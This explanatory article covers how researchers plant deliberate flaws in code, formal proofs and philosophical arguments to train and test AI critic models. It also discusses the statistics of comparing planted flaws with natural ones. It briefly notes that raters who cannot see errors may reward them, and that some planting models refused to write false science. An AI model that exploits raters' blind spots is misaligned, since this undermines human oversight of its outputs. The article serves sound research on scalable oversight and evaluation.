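# Planting deliberate flaws in arguments to train and test critic models

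## What a planted flaw is and why critic models are given them

A critic model is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that reads a text and describes what is wrong with it. The text may be a computer program, a proof, a research plan or an essay. Developers use critics to help people check work that is hard to check unaided, and to produce feedback for training other models. Researchers make much of the material for training and testing critics by deliberately inserting an error into a text and recording what the error is and where it is. Such an error is called a planted flaw, though many authors write "injected", "seeded" or "tampered" instead.

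Researchers plant flaws because nobody has a full list of the errors in an ordinary text. Anyone with enough skill and time can check a critic's complaint, but finding out what the critic missed would take the full list. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for paying contractors to put bugs into the code used to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic. Contractors who rate critiques of unedited code may overlook the same serious problem that the critique overlooked, be unable to verify an obscure claim, or prefer the critique with the better style. Many unedited answers also have no serious error, which leaves a critic little to learn from. A planted bug gives raters a specific error to look for.

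Critics matter most where people can no longer judge an AI system's output unaided. Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model is trained towards the answers they rate highly. A rater who cannot see an error may therefore reward it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in automated research on AI safety, where a system may run an experiment and report the results without recognising that the experiment cannot support the claim.

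### A buggy function and a faulty argument

Take a short Python function whose job is to return the average of the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def average_positive(numbers):
    kept = [n for n in numbers if n >= 0]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The author originally wrote `n > 0`. A researcher changed it to `n >= 0`, so zeros now count and the list 0, 4 gives 2 instead of 4. The researcher's note of this change is the ground truth, the record of the right answer used to score a critic. The function also has an error that nobody planted. If every number in the list is negative, `kept` is empty and the program crashes on a division by zero. This is a natural flaw, a mistake that a human or model makes by accident when writing a text.

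Suppose a critic complains that this function's comparison lets zeros through, that `sum` cannot add decimals, and that `n` is a poor name for a variable. The first complaint is right, the second is false, and the third is a quibble. The last two are false alarms, complaints about something that is not a flaw. Recall is the share of the flaws present that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its complaints that are correct. Measured against the researcher's note, the critic has a recall of one out of one and a precision of one out of three. Its true recall is one out of two, because it missed the crash, but nobody working from the note alone could tell. A better critic that also reported the crash would score lower on precision, because the note does not list the crash.

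A planted flaw shows whether a critic found one particular error, but false alarms need a separate check. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims are more likely to include the bug in question, but also more likely to include nitpicks and invented problems. A critic that objects to everything would therefore find nearly every planted flaw. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests language models as reviewers of Verilog, a language engineers use to describe computer hardware. It pairs each buggy module with a correct one written to the same specification and shows the reviewer one at a time, so it can measure false alarms as well as missed bugs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy modules, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

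Flaws can be planted in arguments in the same way. One argument might run: everyone who lies under oath commits a crime; Ruth lied under oath; so Ruth committed a crime. If the last two statements are swapped, the argument concludes that Ruth lied under oath because she committed a crime. That doesn't follow, since she may have committed some other crime, and the note records this as the flaw. The argument may also have a natural flaw. In many legal systems a lie under oath is perjury only if it concerns something that matters to the case, so the first premise is too sweeping. Anyone can run the function and see it crash, but someone has to judge whether the sweeping premise is a real flaw or only a quibble.

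Because an original argument may have flaws of its own, careful authors make only limited claims about their records of planted flaws. Ebadian and colleagues, who plant flaws in proposals for machine-learning experiments, do not assume that the original proposal is perfect. Their label means only that the edited version is less sound than the original in the respect they changed.

### Earlier uses of deliberate error

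Teachers used deliberate errors long before software existed. Proclus, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century, reports that Euclid wrote a book called the *Pseudaria*, or fallacies, to give beginners in geometry practice at detecting false proofs. According to Proclus, Euclid went through the kinds of fallacy in order, set the true beside the false and joined each refutation to a practical illustration. The book is lost, and Acerbi (2020) notes in *Ψευδαριθμός* that the ancient references to it come mainly from late commentators, so the details of its layout rest on thin evidence. The matched pairs in current benchmarks similarly place sound work next to unsound work.

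In the 1970s software engineers used planted errors for measurement. Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, had proposed hiding random errors in a programmer's code to train and motivate the programmer. He also thought that the rate at which the programmer found these errors would indicate the rate for unknown ones. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, where the system showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance. Harlan Mills of IBM gave the idea a statistical form in 1972. In a 1981 survey of software testing, the US National Bureau of Standards explained that Mills's method estimates the number of original errors from the share of seeded errors that testers find, and that it assumes the two kinds of error are statistically alike. Using a critic's score on planted flaws to predict its performance on natural ones requires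 much the same assumption.

### Three ways in which planted flaws might stand in for natural ones

That assumption combines three claims that can be true or false separately. Level agreement holds when a critic finds the same share of natural flaws as of planted ones. Rank agreement holds when critics that do better on planted flaws also do better on natural ones, even if their detection rates differ between the two. Training transfer holds when training on planted flaws makes a critic better at finding natural ones. The invented figures below illustrate the differences.

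| Critic | Planted flaws found | Natural flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 30% |
| C | 50% | 15% |

Level agreement fails, and anyone who takes 90% as A's chance of catching a real error will expect twice as many catches as A makes. Rank agreement holds, so a user who only wants the best of the three can rely on the planted scores. Suppose C's developers then train it on thousands of planted flaws, after which it finds 85% of planted flaws but still only 15% of natural ones. Training transfer has failed, and the training has also broken rank agreement, because C now beats B on planted flaws but trails it on natural ones. A test that ranks critics correctly may therefore stop doing so once developers train on the same kind of flaw. If C's score on natural flaws had risen to 25%, training transfer would have held, but level agreement would still have failed.

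If each critic finds the same share of planted flaws as of natural ones, the critics rank in the same order on both. The order can differ if the shares match only on average. For example, suppose critic A finds 80% of planted flaws and 60% of natural ones, while critic B finds 60% of planted flaws and 80% of natural ones. Together they average 70% on both kinds, but A ranks first on planted flaws and B ranks first on natural ones.

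Researchers have found failures of both level agreement and training transfer. Level agreement failed in Mahmud's test of hardware reviewers. Mahmud gave 12 models two faulty versions of each of 42 designs, one with a natural bug left by a code-writing model and one with a planted bug, for 504 trials of each kind. The models missed 28 of the natural bugs and 9 of the planted ones. Recall was therefore only slightly lower on natural bugs, at about 94% against 98%, but the models missed them about three times as often. Mahmud tentatively suggests that a planted edit, such as a swapped operator, changes one visible token, while a bug from a code-writing model sits inside code that the model produced to look right.

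*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for the root cause of faults in data pipelines, ranked three models in the same order on planted and natural faults, though this would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini scored 43%, 19% and 11% on planted faults, and 70%, 45% and 10% on natural ones. The two stronger models did better on the natural faults, the reverse of what Mahmud found, so no fixed discount converts a planted score into a natural one. The natural faults were almost all logic mistakes that produced no error message, while the planted ones included structural faults and a mix of silent and visible symptoms.

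Training on planted errors can fail to transfer even when they closely resemble natural ones, at least in arithmetic, so a lack of resemblance may not explain such gaps. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models on planted errors in the hope that they would learn to correct themselves. To check the resemblance, the researchers took 100 multiplication solutions in which a model had made a mistake and sampled 10,000 planted errors for each at the point of the mistake. The samples included nearly all the model's own errors, but the training still did not lead to self-correction.

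All such comparisons have a further limit, because researchers can score a critic only on natural flaws that somebody has already found. McAleese and colleagues took theirs from answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear problem, and they observe that these bugs were typically easier for people to spot than the ones their contractors planted. Mahmud used natural bugs that a simulation test had exposed. Both sets lack the subtle errors that nobody has noticed, which are the ones people most want a critic to find.

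### Philosophical questions

The method is hardest to apply in philosophy, which has nothing like a simulation test. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if nobody has realistic access to a ground-truth answer or a widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most philosophical questions qualify, including those about ethics, free will and consciousness, so "philosophical" and "conceptual" can be used as synonyms. The Riemann hypothesis does not qualify, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. The question of whether a chemical causes cancer does not qualify either. Some subjects include both types of question. In the study of voting systems, for example, whether a set of axioms is consistent is a mathematical question,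 while which properties a system ought to have is a conceptual one.

Cooper and colleagues hold that people can judge arguments on such questions more easily than conclusions, especially when they know the context. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for well-being, and Bob objects that the theory fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People can see that Bob's objection is sensible without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. They can also see that it loses nearly all its relevance if Alice has restricted her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues concede that their view is hard to justify theoretically. They point instead to the history of philosophy, in which few large debates have ended, although both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important.

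If they are right, planted flaws look attractive. A researcher who inserts a contradiction into an argument for utilitarianism knows that the argument is now flawed, whether or not utilitarianism is true. Planting flaws therefore gives researchers a ground truth about the argument even when they have none about its conclusion.

Flaws of this kind may not resemble the ones that matter. One argument in the same dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is mistaken, since one can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. Another critique objects to the second premise, because the argument works only if that premise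 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three expert raters, giving overall marks from 0 to 1, gave the mistaken critique 0, 0 and 0.05, and the sound one 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques sound similar, and a grader who looked only for the phrase "hidden ought" would pass both. The altered argument about Ruth has a faulty form, so a critic that has learned the pattern can catch it without understanding anything about crime. The argument about Aunt Dahlia has a valid form, and its flaw is in what one premise has to mean. It is a contrived puzzle, so it is weak evidence of how often philosophers make this kind of error, but this is the kind that a critic trained on standard fallacies seems most likely to miss.

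False alarms are also harder to count in philosophy, because a complaint about something outside the researcher's note may be right, wrong or something competent people disagree about. When they disagree, the critic's precision depends on who judges the complaint. For example, four of the dataset's raters scored the strength of one critique of an argument for approval voting (where voters may back as many candidates as they like) from 0.55 to 0.94, although their overall scores all fell between 0.27 and 0.35.

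The need for a reliable note of each flaw also limits which flaws researchers can plant. They can insert a contradiction, a fallacy with a textbook name or a misstatement of an opponent's view, and be confident that it is an error. It is much harder to plant a misplaced appeal to intuition or a distinction that adds nothing to the argument, because whether these are errors is often disputed. To find out whether critics that are good at finding the first kind of error are also good at finding the second, researchers would have to score them on natural philosophical flaws, and the only labels available for those are expert judgements.

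## How flaws are planted and checked

The way researchers plant flaws limits which flaws a critic can learn from. Some edit the text using mechanical rules, some pay people to edit it, and some instruct a language model to edit it. They may delete something the text needs instead of adding an error. Researchers then have to check the result, because an edit meant as a flaw may be harmless, impossible to detect or obvious at a glance.

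### Ways of planting a flaw

Mechanical rules take the least effort and compute. A short program goes through a text and swaps an operator, changes a number or inserts "not" into a clause. Software testers have long used such rules, which they call mutation operators. The program can quickly make thousands of edits and log the exact place of each one. The flaws are small and local, like careless mistakes. Mechanical rules cannot pick out the assumption that an argument depends on, or gradually change a definition from one page to the next.

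Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, tested how much the way flaws are planted matters. They work on autoformalisation, in which a model translates mathematical statements from English into a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. A translation can be valid Lean and still differ in meaning from the English, and the critic has to notice the difference. For one training set they planted flaws with six kinds of mechanical edit, such as changing a constant or exponent, or negating an equation. A critic trained on this set flagged only 5.3% of the faulty translations in their test. The same model had flagged 87.3% before any training, so training on the mechanical edits had made it pass nearly everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise surface traces of the edits. A critic trained on flaws written by a language model flagged 83.6%, with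 fewer false alarms than the untrained model, but the comparison favours this critic because the same pipeline produced its training flaws and the test.

People, such as the contractors who put bugs into code for CriticGPT, can plant subtler flaws. Someone who understands a text can damage the step that matters most and adjust other passages to fit. This takes expert time, so the sets are small. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project whose researchers inserted errors by hand into just 13 papers. People also plant only the errors they can think of and explain. A handful of editors will bring their own habits to the work and leave out any mistake they would make themselves without noticing.

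A language model can plant flaws on a larger scale and still fit each one to the text. Xi and colleagues gave a model a machine-learning paper and told it to list the paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim, the model devised an error that would undermine it and produced the original passage, the altered passage and an explanation. It could alter several passages if a single change would have left the paper inconsistent. Otherwise, a small change is best, so that the two versions differ in little besides the flaw.

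In early trials the models tended to make superficial or stylistic mistakes, so Xi and colleagues rewrote the instructions to require a conceptual flaw. Some models also sometimes refused to write false science. The method is cheaper than expert labour, but only about 5% of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote for 623 papers passed all the checks.

When a model plants the flaws, the set also lacks any errors the model cannot devise, and the model's habits may affect the whole set. *FRED* (2025), a project on detecting invented claims in financial text, used three models to plant errors, which reduced dependence on any one model's habits. The researchers still regard some systematic error in the planting as inevitable.

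Deletion adds no new wording, so no odd phrase reveals the flaw. It can produce gaps, such as a missing assumption or condition, but not errors where the argument says something wrong. A program can delete a line, but choosing the right line takes judgement. Wang and colleagues tell their planting model to look for assumptions that are subtle but important. "Missing premise" became their most common category, with 7,243 of 52,521 planted flaws.

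It is often unclear whether a deletion creates a flaw. In the guidelines for this category, Wang and colleagues give the example of a theorem that if a × 1/b = 1, then a = b, without the condition that b is not zero. The theorem is still true in Lean because Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the equation can't hold when b = 0. The formal statement is a faulty translation in that it omits a condition the English one has, but a critic would be right to call it a correct theorem.

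### Checks on a planted flaw

Researchers need to start with reasonably sound originals, because a critic may lose marks for reporting a flaw that was already there instead of the planted one. Xi and colleagues used papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, because reviewers had at least examined them. Wang and colleagues left out two popular collections of formal mathematics because experts had found mistranslations in them.

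The next check is whether the change is really a flaw. Xi and colleagues had a fresh copy of the planting model reject edits that openly pointed out an error or only restated a limitation the paper already admitted. It rejected fewer than 1% of them. People later examined a sample of the finished set and judged 57 of 59 errors planted by GPT-5 to be valid, and 53 of 59 planted by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The invalid ones restated assumptions, simplifications or existing limitations, which are largely what the automatic check was meant to reject.

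*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on errors planted in clean papers, reports a higher rate of doubtful flaws. The researchers audited 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. Most of the doubtful cases were altered numbers or altered empirical claims, probably because an altered number is an error only if something else in the paper determines what it should be.

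A reader has to be able to find a planted flaw from the text alone. If a planter changes a reported accuracy from 71% to 74% and nothing else in the paper depends on it, the figure is false, but nobody without the original data could tell. Xi and colleagues explicitly told the planting model to make its errors detectable from the text, but in a sample of 58 errors their annotators still found one that was not.

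Construction artefacts are harder to rule out. If flawed versions are longer or clumsier than sound ones, a critic can pick them out without understanding the flaws. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) used a model to damage summaries and translations to test automatic scoring methods. The instructions for summaries told the model to stay within 10% of the reference's word count and to write perfect grammar. Researchers can also have the model rewrite the sound versions, so that both versions carry its style. To check for remaining artefacts, they can show a critic the altered passage without the context that makes it wrong. A critic that still picks it out is probably relying on the wording.

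Many researchers discard flaws that are too easy. Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini plant errors in papers, then asked a fresh copy of the same model whether each error was too easy. This cut GPT-5's errors from 9,105 to 1,722. They then dropped edits that they could not match to the paper's text, told the model that the paper contained an error, and discarded every error it found, which left 632. The same steps reduced Gemini's errors from 4,008 to 1,560. They also lost a few more because the altered papers would not compile into a PDF.

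This filter makes a benchmark harder by keeping only the flaws that the planting model failed to find. Natural flaws aren't filtered this way, so a critic's recall on the surviving flaws is a poor guide to how many natural flaws it would catch, and the two rates are unlikely to match. The filter also puts the planting model at a disadvantage against other critics, so Xi and colleagues left out each model's results on its own errors when they ranked the models. GPT-5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's, but Xi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5 wrote harder errors or filtered out more of the easy ones.

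### FormalRx step by step

Wang and colleagues report how many flaws remained after each step of their pipeline.

| Step | Number remaining | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound pairs of English and Lean statements | 17,825 | |
| Faulty versions written by a model | 70,832 | |
| After compilation | 56,673 | Statements that Lean rejects as badly formed |
| After the label check | 52,521 | Flaws without a stable, unambiguous category |

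The sound pairs came from published collections and from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, received each pair with a list of 28 error categories. It chose the categories that could apply and wrote one faulty version for each, about four per pair. In one case, the English statement was about the product of two functions, f and g, and the model changed f × g to f + g in the Lean version. It recorded the category ("operator confusion"), the location, the change and the reason: when g is analytic and never zero, multiplying by it preserves the property in question, but adding it may not.

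The compilation step runs each faulty version through Lean and discards the ones it rejects, about 20% of the total. Without this step, a critic could score well by spotting code that doesn't compile, which Lean already detects. Most of the failures were unrelated to the quality of the planted flaw. Many statements used commands that the current version of Lean no longer accepts, and some clashed with definitions already in the library. Compiling also doesn't show that a statement has the intended meaning. For example, Lean accepted a version in which the planted flaw made a sum stop one term too early.

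For the label check, Claude Sonnet 4 compared each edited statement with its original and assigned the category afresh. In one theorem, the planter had weakened "if and only if" to "implies" and labeled this a faulty conclusion. The check changed the label to misuse of a logical connective. This step removed 4,152 flaws, but it mainly tests what kind of flaw an edit is and is weaker evidence that the edit is a flaw at all. The same model planted and checked the flaws, so if it misunderstood a theorem, the misunderstanding could affect both steps.

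Lean experts then audited samples of the model's work. They judged that it had chosen a suitable category and planted the flaw in 188 of 240 cases (78.3%). For the second pass, the figure was 207 of 240 (86.2%). A separate manual inspection of 200 planted flaws found 98% correctly labelled. These results are hard to reconcile, although the experts had a stricter task for the second pass, since they also judged the location, the reasoning and the suggested correction. The 98% figure is therefore not a safe estimate of the whole set's accuracy.

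Wang and colleagues also found that training on these flaws helped with natural ones in most comparisons, though the gains were modest for the larger model. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Their main critic, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 0.833 to 0.881 on planted flaws. On one collection of natural mistranslations it improved from 0.565 to 0.596. On another it slipped from 0.507 to 0.502, but that collection has known labeling errors, so the small drop may mean nothing. Their smallest critic gained more on natural mistranslations, rising from 0.503 to 0.586 and from 0.426 to 0.541.

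### Four flaws planted in an argument of Epicurus

In FormalRx, the Lean version should mean the same thing as the English statement, so any difference in meaning is a fault. Flaws planted in a philosophical argument are harder to check because the only reference is the original argument, which people may already dispute.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) argued that death is not bad for the one who dies. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he reasons that good and evil consist in sensation and that death is the loss of sensation. A planter might write this as:

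1. Something is bad for a person only if the person can experience it.
2. Nobody can experience their own death.
3. So death is not bad for the person who dies.

Here "death" means being dead, not dying. Cyr sets out a similar version in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* and calls it valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The original can hardly be "sound enough" in any stronger sense, because the vast majority of philosophers reject the conclusion, as Jens Johansson notes. Many hold that death harms people by depriving them of the good things more life would have brought. Broome (2008) argues in *What is your life worth?* that even Epicurus's own hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, implies that death normally harms us.

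If the argument is valid and the conclusion false, at least one premise must be false. Most philosophers would therefore agree with a critic that attacked line 1 of the unedited argument, but the complaint would count as a false alarm under the planter's record.

The planter now makes four flawed versions, each with one edit to the original:

| Planted flaw | Edit | Explanation the planter records |
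|---|---|---|
| Shifted meaning | Line 3 becomes "So death, however slow, is not bad for the person who dies." | "Death" means being dead in line 2 but dying in line 3. People can feel pain while they are dying. |
| False premise | Line 1 becomes "Something is bad for a person only if the person experiences it." | Line 1 is false. If friends secretly betray someone, that is bad for the person even if they never find out. |
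| Reversed inference | Lines 2 and 3 change places: "Death is not bad for the person who dies. So nobody can experience their own death." | Some things that people can experience are not bad. If the dead lived on happily, the premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. |
| Deleted premise | Line 1 is missing. | Nothing connects being unable to experience death with its not being bad. |

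A competent reader would accept the label on the reversed inference, because the happy afterlife is a clear counterexample whether or not anyone believes in an afterlife.

The shifted meaning is also safe, because everyone in this debate agrees that dying can be painful. However, critics can correctly describe the flaw in two ways. One critic may say that the word changes its meaning. Another may read "death" as "dying" throughout, which makes the argument valid but line 2 false. A grader who accepts only the explanation in the record would wrongly fail the second critic.

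Readers would disagree about whether the planted premise is false. The example of the secret betrayal comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used it against Epicurus. Cyr finds it convincing but acknowledges that a determined Epicurean could deny that the betrayal is bad for someone who never learns of it. The edit also brings line 1 closer to one reading of Epicurus, in which good and evil "consist in" sensation and a bad thing therefore has to be felt. The unedited line, which requires only that the person could feel it, is closer to the translation in *Vitae philosophorum*, the ancient collection of philosophers' lives that preserves the letter. In that translation, good and evil "imply sentience".

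An Epicurean can also use the difference between the two lines as a defence. The betrayed person could have found out, while the dead cannot, so the betrayal case does not refute the unedited line. The philosopher John Martin Fischer answers with a modified case in which a man called White stands ready to stop the victim from ever learning of the betrayal. The betrayal still seems bad for the victim, although the victim cannot experience it. If it is bad for the victim, the unedited line is false too.

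The planter could avoid most of this dispute by recording only that the edited premise claims more than the original and is open to an objection that the original is not. Anyone who accepts the edited line 1 must also accept the original, because a person who experiences something can experience it, but someone can accept the original and reject the edited line. Epicureans and their opponents could both agree to this record, even though they disagree about whether either premise is true.

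The deleted premise raises a different dispute, over whether an omission is a flaw at all. People often leave premises unstated and expect readers to supply them. Epicurus does this elsewhere in the letter when he argues that death is nothing to us because it is absent while we exist and we are absent once it comes. He does not say there why something can be bad for a person only if it happens while they exist.

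Cyr discusses two ways to fill the gap. Martha Nussbaum adds the premise that an event is good or bad for someone only if that person exists at the time as a subject of possible experience. Johansson adds the premise that anything bad for a person is bad for them at some time. Neither treats the gap as the mistake. A critic might also be right to fill the gap in the planter's version with a premise other than the deleted one, but a strict grader would mark it wrong.

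The remaining checks are also hard to pass. Deleting one line of three shortens the argument by far more than a 10% tolerance allows, and "however slow" is the only phrase of its kind in the text. Because the argument is famous, a model that has seen it many times in training could notice that the reversed version has the wrong conclusion without working out why the inference fails. Xi and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by using only recent papers, and anyone planting flaws in philosophical arguments would similarly need newly written ones.

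Even then, the two checks together might discard every flaw planted in this argument. A filter for easy flaws would probably remove the reversed inference and the shifted meaning, which a strong model should find at once. A strict test of whether each change is really a flaw would remove the false premise as first recorded, and perhaps the deletion.

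## The conditions under which planted flaws can stand in for natural ones

A planted flaw can pass every check and still be easier or harder to find than a natural flaw of the same kind. A critic's recall is an average over all the flaws in a set, so it can also differ between planted and natural flaws if the planted set contains the various kinds of flaw in different proportions from ordinary texts. Researchers can correct for this second difference if they know the natural proportions, but they can measure a difference in difficulty only by testing the critic on natural flaws.

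### Why recall differs

Suppose a critic finds 90% of local errors, such as a wrong number or a stray "not", and 20% of omissions, such as a missing premise. If a researcher plants 90 local errors and 10 omissions, the critic finds 81 of the local errors and 2 of the omissions, so its recall is 0.83. If natural flaws are 40% local errors and 60% omissions, then out of 100 natural flaws the critic finds 36 local errors and 12 omissions. Its recall drops to 0.48, although each kind of flaw is as hard to find as before.

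Real models' catch rates can differ this much between kinds of flaw. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models as checkers of answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. It made two faulty copies of each of 240 keys, adding two wrong answers to one copy and deleting two right answers from the other. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong answers but recovered only 10–15% of the deleted ones. A model can check a wrong answer that is in the key, but it has to think of a missing one itself.

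The gap between planted and natural recall splits into two sums over the kinds of flaw:

planted recall − natural recall = sum of (p − n) × r + sum of n × (r − s)

For each kind of flaw, p is its share of the planted flaws and n is its share of the natural ones, while r and s are the critic's recall on planted and natural flaws of that kind. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from the different mix of kinds, and the second is the part that comes from different difficulty within a kind. In the example so far, r and s are equal, so the whole gap of 0.35 comes from the mix. In the table below, the only change is that natural flaws are harder to find, with a recall of 0.7 on local errors and 0.1 on omissions.

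| Kind | p | n | r | s | Gap from mix | Gap from difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local errors | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Omissions | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| All flaws | | | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The critic's natural recall is now 0.34, and the gap of 0.49 is the sum of 0.35 and 0.14.

The gap between planted and natural flaws can come from a different mix of kinds or from a difference in difficulty within each kind, and how much counts as each depends on how finely researchers sort the flaws. For example, "omission" may cover both a missing definition that any reader would want and a missing assumption that only a specialist would think of. If planted omissions are mostly of the first sort and natural ones mostly of the second, the difference counts as difficulty. If researchers split omissions into these two kinds, it counts as a difference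 in mix. Finer kinds therefore make more of the gap correctable, but they leave fewer planted flaws of each kind for measuring recall.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, varied how hard planted defects were to detect while keeping the kinds of defect the same. They damaged sound research proposals in one of three places: the link to earlier papers, the choice of metric, or the result that would refute the hypothesis. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the damaged versions with the sound ones. When the damage was obvious, the model preferred the sound proposal in all 40 comparisons for each kind. When the damage was subtler and written to look natural, its net preference for the sound version was 0.55 for links to earlier papers, 0.78 for metrics and 0.54 for refuting results, where zero means no preference. This is evidence that difficulty can vary a lot within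 a kind, but not of how hard natural defects are to detect, because both sets of defects were planted.

### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting averages the critic's recall on each kind of planted flaw, weighted by that kind's share of natural flaws. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.48. If planted and natural flaws of each kind are equally hard, 0.48 is the critic's true recall on natural flaws. If natural flaws are harder, as in the table, the true recall is 0.34, and nothing in the planted data would reveal the 0.14 difference.

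Reweighting also fails when natural texts contain a kind of flaw that nobody planted. Suppose 30% of the natural flaws are local errors, 50% are omissions, and 20% are appeals to intuition that don't support the conclusion, a kind that is hard to plant. At the planted recall rates of 0.9 for local errors and 0.2 for omissions, the first two kinds contribute 0.27 and 0.10 to overall recall. The appeals to intuition could add between 0 and 0.20, so the critic's overall recall is between 0.37 and 0.57. A researcher who drops these appeals and rescales the other two kinds to 100% will get 0.46, but only by assuming that the critic's recall on the appeals equals its average recall on the other flaws.

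Small samples also make the reweighted recall noisy. The critic's recall of 0.2 on omissions came from finding 2 out of 10. Had it found 1, the reweighted recall would have been 0.42, and had it found 3, 0.54. Reweighting magnifies this noise because it gives a large weight to a kind of flaw that was rarely planted. It's safer to plant similar numbers of each kind and apply the natural proportions afterwards.

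Data on how often each kind of flaw occurs naturally are seldom available. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in ten papers, sampled equally across error categories. The paper acknowledges that the errors AI reviewers miss could be the most common and important ones, and suggests weighting the scores by how often each category occurs in a random sample of papers. In the set of tampered experiment proposals by Ebadian and colleagues, 20.5% of the flaws are confounded comparisons and only 2.8% are data leaks, but these shares result from how the flaws were planted and filtered. Ebadian and colleagues say that the real-world frequencies are unknown and that readers should not treat the models' accuracy as an estimate of harm in practice.

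Without the proportions, a researcher can still give a range for recall on natural flaws. If the planted set covers every natural kind and difficulty matches within each, that recall must lie between the critic's recall on its worst kind and its recall on its best. This range can be wide. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews papers, found 8.9% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers and between 50% and 53% of each of the three other types. Its overall score of 40.7% therefore depends heavily on how many citation errors the researchers planted.

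### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Counting the natural flaws in a sample of texts gives the proportions only of the flaws that somebody noticed. Software engineers had the same difficulty with bugs, and Harlan Mills's seeding estimate was an attempt to solve it. A 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits the idea to Mills's internal memoranda and compares it with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them, release them and later see what share of a second catch has tags. Mills's version skips the first catch and adds marked individuals to the population. The formula is:

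natural total = natural found × planted total ÷ planted found

Suppose a programmer plants 100 errors, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural errors. If they find natural errors at the same 80% rate, there were 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 natural errors, and 10 remain. But the test results would be the same if they found only 40% of natural errors, in which case there were 100, and 60 remain.

The 1977 report also explains that if some errors are inherently hard to find and testers find only the easier ones, the estimate covers only the easier ones and comes out too low. A low estimate is more dangerous than a high one for someone relying on a critic, because it makes the text look cleaner than it is.

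Chance can also distort the estimate when the numbers are small. In one of the report's examples, a program has 80 original errors and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 of them. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula correctly estimates 80 original errors. If 4 are planted, the estimate is 105, and if 6 are planted, it is 63. Estimates from testing a critic on a few dozen planted flaws would be about as unstable.

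The same report shows how to handle errors of unequal difficulty. Suppose a program has 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium ones and 200 hard ones, including 100 that the programmer planted in the same proportions (60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard). A tester finds 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and no hard ones. Of the planted errors, the tester would be expected to find 24 easy, 5 medium and no hard ones. Nobody can estimate the number of hard errors separately, because the formula would divide by the zero planted hard errors found. But dividing all 580 errors found by the tester's 29% success rate on the planted ones gives 2,000, the correct total, because the ten hard planted errors lower the success rate to account for the hard errors that the tester missed. The method works only if the programmer knows the proportions beforehand and can plant hard errors that are as hard to find as the natural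 ones.

If a critic finds some flaws of each kind, researchers can apply the formula to each kind separately. The critic in the earlier example finds 36 local errors and 12 omissions among 100 natural flaws. Local errors make up 75% of these finds, so weighting the critic's recall on each kind by its share of the finds would give an overall recall of 0.73, far above the true 0.48. Dividing each count by the critic's recall on that kind gives the correct mix of 40 local errors (36 ÷ 0.9) and 60 omissions (12 ÷ 0.2).

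*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* makes a similar proposal. The best AI reviewer would find errors in ordinary papers, and researchers would multiply its count in each category by the inverse of the false negative rate, the share of errors missed. Taken literally, this is the wrong multiplier. In the example, the reviewer misses 10% of local errors, so its 36 finds would become 360. The right multiplier is the inverse of recall. Even with that fix, the method still relies on the assumption it was supposed to avoid, because it uses recall on planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones the reviewer missed.

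*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports an early test of whether planted errors are about as hard to detect as natural ones. Researchers took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 copies, each with one planted error. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged up to very hard ones, which the researchers took as support for roughly equal difficulty. This support is fairly weak, since two groups can cover the same range and have different averages. Errors of the same type also differed in difficulty, so sorting flaws by type does not by itself make planted and natural ones comparable.

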